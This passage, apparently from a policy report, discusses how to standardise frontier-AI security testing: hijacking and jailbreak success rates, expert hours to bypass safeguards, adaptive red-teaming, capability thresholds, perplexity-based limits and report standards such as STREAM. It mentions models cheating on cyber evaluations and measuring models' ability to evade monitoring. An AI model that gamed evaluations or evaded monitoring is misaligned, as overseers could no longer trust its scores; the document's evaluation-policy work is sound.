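Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 scenarios, and an attack has a 5% success rate on the first attempt against both. Against the first model, the attack has a 5% chance of working on each attempt in every scenario, so after 20 attempts at each it will have succeeded in about 64 of them. Against the second, it always works in five scenarios and never in the other 95, so it will succeed in only five, however often the attacker tries.

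The published results in the table show the effect. The Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, which reported on tests of an agent using a graphical interface without extra safeguards. CAISI's figures are averages over its five hostile tasks.

| Test | Reported by | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
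| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

In all four cases, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Outside a test, attackers may also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But a company that notices early attempts may block later ones.

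Since neither rate can be calculated from the other, evaluators should measure and report both. They should also say whether the attacker repeated the same text or could revise it between attempts. Developers don't do this consistently. In VentureBeat's comparison of four companies, Anthropic gave results for one, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no hijacking test for Gemini 3.

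Attackers can also repeat an attack by sending it to many people. An email that hijacks 0.5% of the agents that read it would hijack, on average, 50 out of 10,000, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Which measures a baseline could standardise

Success rates are the easiest results to compare, but only between tests that count the same things. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the same successes amount to 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparing success rates is justified only if they are valid measurements of a clearly defined threat, and warns that judges are often highly imperfect. Even a small judging error matters when attacks rarely succeed. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a model with a true rate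 of 0.5% will appear to have a rate of about 1.5%.

A success rate in tests also doesn't predict the chance of a real breach. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found a 3.77% success rate for attacks hidden in material the agent read. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that this rate applies to OpenAI's test environments, and that the chance of a real breach also depends on how often anyone attacks and what the agent can access.

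The time experts need to bypass a model's misuse safeguards is often more informative than a pass or fail result. UK AISI has found a universal bypass for every system it has tested, so pass or fail results would make them all look equally weak. Experts needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The first model had a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new attack.

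The number of hours needed to break a model's defenses depends heavily on who does the testing, and an automated attack could make an old figure meaningless. A baseline could specify the testers' qualifications and a fixed budget, such as five people with 40 hours each, and require the evaluator to report how long each tester took. If nobody succeeds, the evaluator should report "more than 40 hours" rather than "secure".

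Breadth is how much of the model's protection fails. For hijacking, a simple measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, which was 13 out of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For misuse, evaluators could count the harmful topics on which a bypass works. UK AISI often found bypasses much more easily outside biology, even in the same model, so a good result for biology is little evidence that the model's protections against hacking misuse will hold.

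Counting successful attacks is a poor way to measure how varied they are. Zorz describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, one of which found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers trained copies of a small model to resist each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their difficulty. The most effective new attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers say this happened because attack tools tend to reword the same few tricks. With only 40 tasks, the result is weak evidence about the training, but it is a good reason to group similar attacks before counting them.

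How quickly a developer fixes a bypass matters because someone will eventually find a way past almost any safeguard. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its model and filters every 24 hours. An evaluator could report a bypass and measure how long it takes until the same attack, and reworded versions of it, stop working. This measurement requires a service that is already running, so it can't be part of a test before release.

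| Measure | Most useful for | What the baseline would have to fix | Ready to standardise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, for one and for many attempts | Hijacking | Scenarios, definition of success, number of attempts | Yes |
| Breadth of failure | Hijacking and misuse | List of scenarios or topics, effort spent on each | Yes |
| Expert hours to first success | Misuse | Testers' skills, access and time limit | Partly |
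| Time to repair | Services already in use | When the clock starts and stops | The definition, but not as a release test |

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Once a test is public, developers can train a model to resist the particular attacks in it. The model's score would then improve more than its security. Developers could do this without intending to cheat, because training on known attacks is a normal way to harden an agent.

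The evidence for this objection is strong. CAISI's 11% and 81% were for the same model, the first with existing attacks and the second with attacks developed for that model. In the research that Zorz describes, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against small models trained with a new defence. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. Those tasks were unusually hard, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer that published only the first would give far too much reassurance.

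Adaptive testing, in which people or programs adjust their attacks to the model, is closer to what real attackers do, but no two tests are quite the same. If one team breaks a model in three hours and another team takes nine hours to break a different one, the second model may be stronger or the second team may be worse, so a regulator could hardly penalise a company on the basis of those times.

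Competitions solve part of the problem by having the same people attack many models in the same period. Most of the models in Gray Swan's competition had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the organisers hid the models' names. Participants still chose where to focus their effort, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

Researchers can also save successful attacks and try them on later models. When Dziemian and colleagues did this, 45% of the saved attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The results depend heavily on which attacks are saved. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look almost perfect.

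A baseline needs both kinds of test. Every evaluator could run the fixed test, and a poor result would be clear evidence of a problem, since a model that fails against known attacks is unlikely to withstand new ones. A good result would only qualify the model for adaptive testing under a standard budget. To make the adaptive results more comparable, each team could also attack a reference model, preferably an open-weight one that nobody will update. If a team took twice as long as other teams to break the reference model, readers would have reason to treat that team's other results with caution.

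Recent progress makes adaptive testing more important. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%. Once several models block every attack in a test, only new attacks can distinguish between them.

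### Open-weight models

Testing whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests is of little use for judging the risk of misuse. As with stolen weights, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair that copy or ban its user. Evaluators should therefore assume the safeguards will fail and rely on capability tests of the model without them.

The exception is a safeguard that limits what the model knows, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. The test should then measure how much data, computing and expert time someone would need to put the knowledge back. UK AISI tried this approach on open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. In October 2026 it reported that filtering the training data was effective and selective but might not survive fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset).

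Hijacking tests remain useful for open-weight models because the person running the model is the victim and wants its defences to work. A hospital that installs such a model has no reason to remove its defences. But the attacker can practise on a private copy indefinitely, so the test should allow far more attempts and full knowledge of the weights. The hospital may also add its own filters, which the attacker can't download, and only a test of the hospital's complete system would show how much they help.

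## Setting levels and revising them as models improve

A baseline has to sort scores into a few levels so that a buyer or regulator knows when to do something different. A hospital that knows only that a model solved 48% of a set of hacking tasks can't tell whether to worry.

Thresholds can apply to a model's capabilities, the risk it poses or the computing used to train it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A risk threshold might be a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster each year. No test of a model can measure that chance, because it also depends on how many people want to cause a disaster and what other resources they have. A baseline of model tests therefore mainly needs capability thresholds.

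Most large developers have already set levels, which they describe in words. The table shows four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, taken from METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies.

| Developer and level | Whom the model would help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Not in the definition |
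| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people with some scientific education | Develop a new threat (experts) or a known one (others) | Not in the definition |

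A model could reach one of these levels and not another, even though they look similar. OpenAI always compares with 2021, so a new model could reach High without adding anything to what people can already download. None of the definitions includes a score, so someone has to decide which test results would show that a novice could make the weapon.

### From scores to levels

The simplest method is to fix a score in advance. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised in its safety policy to begin full tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. METR found that Magic and xAI, unlike most developers, rely heavily on benchmark numbers.

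A fixed score threshold is easy to check and hard to explain away, but it becomes outdated as models improve. Leading models now score far above 50% on LiveCodeBench, so passing that mark no longer distinguishes a worrying model from an ordinary one. A threshold also means little unless the baseline fixes the computing budget. UK AISI found that raising the budget even changed how fast frontier models appeared to be improving.

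Another method is to compare the new model with a named older one. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a proposed policy for developers well behind the leaders, uses the frontier models of early 2024 for this comparison. A developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if, among other conditions, the model is less capable overall than those models and scores substantially lower than both they and human experts do on cheap tests of hazardous abilities. Government testers already make similar comparisons. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

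An evaluator using this method can replace outdated tasks, as long as they can also run the reference model on the new ones. The reference must be a specific model, because nearly every model would meet a standard of "weaker than the best model available", however dangerous the best one became. The reference model should also be open-weight, partly because a company can withdraw a closed model. A closed model may also have a harmless record because of its safeguards, so that record is poor evidence that its underlying abilities are safe.

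In the remaining method, experts weigh several kinds of evidence and judge which level fits. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it wants flexibility while the science is young. METR's example policy has developers use test results, analysis of possible attacks, and the scale and probability of harm to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

Judgement can account for things a score leaves out, such as an uplift trial having too few participants, but a different panel might reach a different verdict. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* raises the problem of how different observers could measure Anthropic's levels consistently. Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), and shared its list of worrying weapons capabilities only with selected organisations.

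METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows how hard it may be for outsiders to check such a verdict. METR's researchers saw a great deal of private evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

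A baseline could combine the methods. Evaluators would use a fixed score to choose which models need a closer look, then compare those models with a reference model. A panel would assign the level and publish its reasons. An unlucky or outdated score would then lead to more work rather than a wrong level.

### The November hazard scale

The November 2026 proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, models its public hazard levels on those for nuclear and biological dangers. American laboratories that handle microbes, for example, work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own required precautions. Level 1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill and requires little more than ordinary good practice. Level 4 is for deadly microbes that often have no treatment, and it requires sealed laboratories and the strictest protective equipment.

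AI policy could tie precautions to hazard in the same way. At one level, a developer might only have to report its results. At the next, it might need tested safeguards and have to protect the model's weights from criminal groups.

But an agency with a scale still needs a way to decide which level a model belongs to. Biosafety experts assign microbes to levels by judgement, considering how easily a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. They also have more time than AI evaluators, because a known microbe rarely becomes much more dangerous within a year. Nobody can contain an open-weight model after release the way a laboratory contains a microbe, so a high level would have to take effect before the developer published the weights.

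A model should have a separate level for each threat. With a single overall level, a water utility and a health agency would get the same information about a model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology.

### Errors near the threshold

Suppose the threshold for serious hacking ability is 50% on a test of about 100 tasks, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. A model whose true success rate is 45% will reach 50% by luck about 16% of the time. The test will miss a model whose true rate is 55% just as often, and a model exactly at the threshold half the time.

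If missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, the evaluator should lower the trigger, the score at which it acts. With a trigger of 42%, the evaluator misses a model whose true score is 50% only if the model scores more than 1.6 standard errors too low, which happens about 5% of the time. The table shows the false alarms that a lower trigger causes and how a longer test reduces them.

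| Model's true success rate | Flagged with trigger of 50%, 100 tasks | Flagged with trigger of 42%, 100 tasks | Flagged with trigger of 46%, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| 45% | 16% | 73% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 55% | 84% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

With 100 tasks, the lower trigger would flag about a third of models whose true rate is 40%. Using 400 tasks would halve the standard error, so the evaluator could raise the trigger to 46% and still catch 95% of models at the threshold. This would eliminate almost all the false alarms about models at 40%.

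Few evaluators can run 400 difficult tasks on every model, but they don't need that many for models that score 10% or 90%. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. A baseline could allow this if evaluators set the stopping rule beforehand. Otherwise a developer could stop the test as soon as the score happened to be below the trigger.

Retesting creates a similar loophole. A model whose true score is 55% has a 16% chance of scoring below 50% on one test, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in three tests with fresh tasks. If the developer reports only its most favourable result, the real error rate is much higher than the official one. Evaluators should therefore combine all valid runs.

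These calculations do not account for weak elicitation, and adding more tasks would not fix it. A government could have a second team retest a few models each year and use the differences in results to decide how much further to lower the trigger.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

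Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Language models learn by guessing the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece, and the text has N pieces, then:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not propose a first limit or say who would enforce it, but they wanted the limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

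The idea came from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which developers would stay within until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better monitoring tools. The essay gave a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and scores below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the formula above, perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these figures must be on another scale, most likely a form of the loss.

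Developers can calculate the measure before a model has learned to use tools or follow instructions, and no one has to write dangerous test questions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out these drawbacks with figures.

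The most serious problem with using loss as the measure is that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

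Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

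The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest, because Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

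Perplexity could at most serve as an early warning in a security baseline, because a model trained without material on hacking might predict ordinary text about as well as one trained with it. A regulator also can't compare the companies' published figures, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A government could supply a secret set of texts and have every developer report the loss per character, but this would not prevent the gaming that Kaplan describes.

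Computing thresholds have a similar weakness, and some are already law. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments were assuming AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as developers were turning to other methods. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall outside the law's definition about a year after it passed.

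### Guidance and models on different timetables

NIST's drafts on testing are out for comment while developers release the models that evaluators would use them on.

| NIST draft | Published | Comments close | Frontier models in the same months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark testing | 30 January 2026 | End of March 2026 | UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, soon after comments closed |
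| Attack taxonomy | 9 November 2026 | 18 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November; GPT-6.2 Astra the same month |
| Uplift trials | 24 November 2026 | 22 February 2027 | An unreleased Anthropic model from November, clearly stronger than Fable 5.2 |

NIST sent out its attack taxonomy the day Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2. By the time comments on the uplift draft close, that model will be more than three months old. The gap is wider for models that companies have not released. Anthropic has disclosed results for three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

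Evaluation methods, such as the formula for a standard error, can stay the same for several generations of models, but levels go out of date much faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that from April 2024 the best score on its index of general capability rose almost twice as fast as before. UK AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, and by December most new models could pass a threshold that only the best model reached in January.

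### A timetable for revision

The baseline should therefore have a main document that changes slowly and annexes that the issuing body can replace separately. One possible timetable is:

| Part | Routine review | Expires after | Early review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and statistical rules (main document) | Every two years | Four years | Someone finds an error that would change a model's level |
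| List of threats (main document) | Every year | Two years | A serious incident fits none of the threats |
| Thresholds, triggers and reference models (annex) | Every six months | One year | A trial with people contradicts a level, or better elicitation raises scores past a trigger |
| Tasks and attacks (annex) | Every three months | Six months | A model solves more than 80% of the tasks, the answers leak, or cheating invalidates scores |

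If an agency set a threshold using scores that models had gained partly by cheating, it would have to review the threshold early and recalculate it. This is a realistic possibility, because UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

After a threshold expires, a score above it should still be a reason for concern, but a score below it should no longer be treated as reassurance. If the agency fell behind in revising its thresholds, buyers would then have less reassurance rather than an outdated certificate.

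Developers already revise their own rules in numbered versions. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its safety framework in September 2025, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. An example policy from METR (2025) has a section on events that should make a developer reassess its framework. NIST's attack taxonomy includes the year in its document number, SP 2400-102e2026.

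Version numbers matter because a model's level can change when only the test has changed. Before switching to a new version, the agency should run both versions on the same few models, including the reference model. If they all score 15 points lower on the new version, that version is harder and the agency should lower the thresholds too.

The EU's code of practice has a neater trigger for revision. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. When a model reaches the top tier, the developer must add a higher one. A government could adopt the same rule for its own scale so that leading models don't all end up at the highest level with no way to tell them apart.

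Frequent revision costs money, and CAISI has little. It could share the work with UK AISI, with each agency writing new tasks for half the threats. Short comment periods for the annexes would also help. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the law generally doesn't require the agency to spend two or three months collecting comments before changing a number.

### Standardising early or waiting

Britain has chosen to start with best practice and leave formal standards until later. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) sets out the plan, which follows the prime minister's promise to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now emerge during a model's development. Without seeking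 to impose requirements, it wants to work out better practices with developers and other governments' experts, which could then inform technical standards.

The institute has little choice about that last point. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Working with developers first should produce practices that engineers can follow. But it also gives companies a lot of influence over what counts as good practice, and those that don't want thresholds have good reason to prolong the early stage.

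OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes a similar approach to its own rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough. OpenAI wants this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In September it published early guidelines for the documentation, which it said it expected to change. Developers can follow such guidelines immediately, but an auditor could not yet fail a developer for falling short of them.

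The argument for waiting is that a bad measure is hard to remove once laws and contracts depend on it. SB 53's computing threshold already looks doubtful, although the law has a state agency recommend updates every year. The perplexity proposal is a more encouraging example, because Kaplan took only 12 days to publish figures showing that the measure would rank some models in the wrong order, and no government had yet written it into law.

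If an agency waits to set thresholds, developers will keep setting their own, and a buyer comparing two models will have to work out whether one company's "High" is another's "CBRN-3". The science will not settle soon either, because each generation of models creates new problems for testers, so an agency that waits for a lasting threshold may never publish one.

How long the agency waits before publishing a threshold should depend on what happens when a model crosses it. If a score above 42% only means that the evaluator runs more tasks and calls in experts, a badly chosen threshold wastes a few weeks of work, and the agency can correct it in the next annex. The agency could publish such thresholds now, marked as provisional. If crossing the threshold would keep a model off the market, the agency should first test the threshold on models already in use and publish how often it would have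 missed a dangerous model or stopped a harmless one.

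## Reporting the results

A threshold helps a buyer or regulator only if they can tell how the evaluator got the score. Suppose a new model scores 41% on a hacking test with a threshold of 42%. It may have fallen short because the evaluator tested an unfinished version, left the safeguards on or allowed too little computing power.

A report should start with the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active. Outside testers often get a copy before the developer has finished training it. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, specified in one report that it had tested the more recent of two pre-release versions, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. A report should describe the threat just as precisely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' chemical and biological testing. Anthropic had run its final tests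 on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none of them covered chemical weapons.

The reader also needs to know what the tasks were and how the evaluator elicited the model's ability and scored its answers. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by its developer, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that readers generally shouldn't compare the company's latest scores directly with those in earlier reports, because its graders, datasets and policies have changed.

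The remaining essentials are a human score for comparison, a measure of uncertainty, and an explanation of how the result affected the evaluator's conclusion.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that turns most of these needs into a checklist for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One of the eight authors was an independent researcher, and the others came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and the research group GovAI. They consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

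| Category | Criteria | What the report must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and attacker in question; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; an example task |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of tasks; origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how consistently |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and computing budget |
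| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | Human participants, their scores and their working conditions, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusion about risk; what would have changed it; likely improvement; time for review; disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only the criterion's stated minimum, and no points otherwise. For example, reporting a score with a labelled confidence interval earns half a point for uncertainty, and also reporting the number of runs earns the full point. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so usually only 19 to 23 of the 28 apply to a given test.

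McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion. This seems too strict for a public baseline, since a report could fail for omitting how its graders were recruited. A government could instead require a few fields, such as the model version, safeguards, number of tasks, elicitation and uncertainty, and publish each report's score on the rest.

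Developers don't lose points for leaving out dangerous details if they show them to an independent party, such as a government testing institute, and include its statement in the report. They can also black out parts of an example question. One of the standard's sample answers hides the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but still shows how long and technical a good answer has to be. Readers who can't see the details have to trust the independent party, so the report should name it and describe what it checked.

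STREAM grades the report of a test, not the test itself, so a developer could run a very weak test, describe it honestly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They also give no credit for information that appears only in another document, because a reader might never find it.

### How developers' reports scored

Two months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, applied it to published reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They chose the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because these were among the most detailed available.

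The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one developer, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one. A company could therefore improve its reports a good deal just by copying what its rivals already do.

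None of the developers satisfied the other seven criteria. They didn't give example questions, fully describe their elicitation, or specify concrete results that would have changed their conclusions. Example questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether these required planning or just recalling facts.

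One of the o3 results shows how leaving out a test's limitations can mislead readers. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models its harder version, in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published, but OpenAI could still have explained that an easier format might hide an improvement.

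Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. On one of the tests, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had.

Three reports are a small sample, and all came out before STREAM, so the study can't show whether developers would follow the standard. The scorers had also written the standard, although they sent their scores to the companies and considered any objections. The scorers thought reporting had become more detailed over time.

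### Official guidance and the EU's model report

NIST's draft on automated testing also covers reporting, but it offers advice rather than a scored checklist, so an outsider would find it hard to use it to show that a developer had left out something essential. STREAM has five criteria on interpreting results, which the international network's guidance omits. But STREAM has no criteria on cheating or on models recognising a test, so a baseline should add the network's checks for both.

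Developers who sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a model report when they release a model in Europe. In it, they describe the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and identify conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they generally have to update the report at least every six months.

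The EU code also requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is better than STREAM's single example, because developers can't pick the samples that look best. But the code has developers publish only a summary of their report, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. It also lets them choose how to present their results, so even the AI Office may have trouble comparing two developers' scores. A public baseline could combine STREAM's fixed fields with the EU's random samples, redacted where necessary.

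A report published at release may come too late for risks from a company's internal use of its model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code all require reports on the risks of internal use, and the guide offers one format for all three.

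### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The US government has published several evaluations of its own, mostly because the *2025 AI Action Plan* directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. In December, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

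| | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| What CAISI tested | 19 benchmarks, covering capability, attack resistance and political narratives; also cost and adoption | Eight capability benchmarks; censorship and adoption | Nine capability benchmarks; cost |
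| Capability | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | 50.5% and 40.0% on two hacking benchmarks (GPT-5: 65.6% and 73.5%) | About eight months behind the US frontier; 32% on hacking (GPT-5.5: 71%) |
| Attack resistance | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to be hijacked as US frontier models; it answered 94% of malicious requests under a common bypass (US models: 8%) | No results | No results |
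| Main omissions | In the announcement, the hijacking rates behind the ratio | Attack resistance; weapons-related biology and chemistry; uncertainty | Attack resistance; weapons-related biology and chemistry; uncertainty for each benchmark; status of safeguards |

Phrases like "over 20% more tasks" are easy to misread because the figure could be a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. In the scores CAISI published with the Kimi evaluation, GPT-5 solved 65.6% of one hacking benchmark and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 36.7%. GPT-5 therefore led by 29 percentage points and solved 79% more tasks. The second figure is probably why iHLS, a security news site, reported a gap of up to 80% from the September evaluation. Giving both models' scores would have avoided the confusion.

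The hijacking ratio has a similar problem. R1-0528 would be 12 times as easy to hijack whether the rates were 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. For some uses, a bank might accept an agent that attackers could hijack 12% of the time, but not one they could hijack 60% of the time.

The Kimi page refers readers to the earlier report for its methods, so it is hard to interpret on its own. CAISI called the model a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi was about 14 points ahead on one hacking benchmark and level on the other, but the page has no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether either result could be due to chance. CAISI was more careful about censorship, warning readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones because it had expanded its set of questions.

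For V4 Pro, CAISI also combined its tests into a single scale, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that each 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

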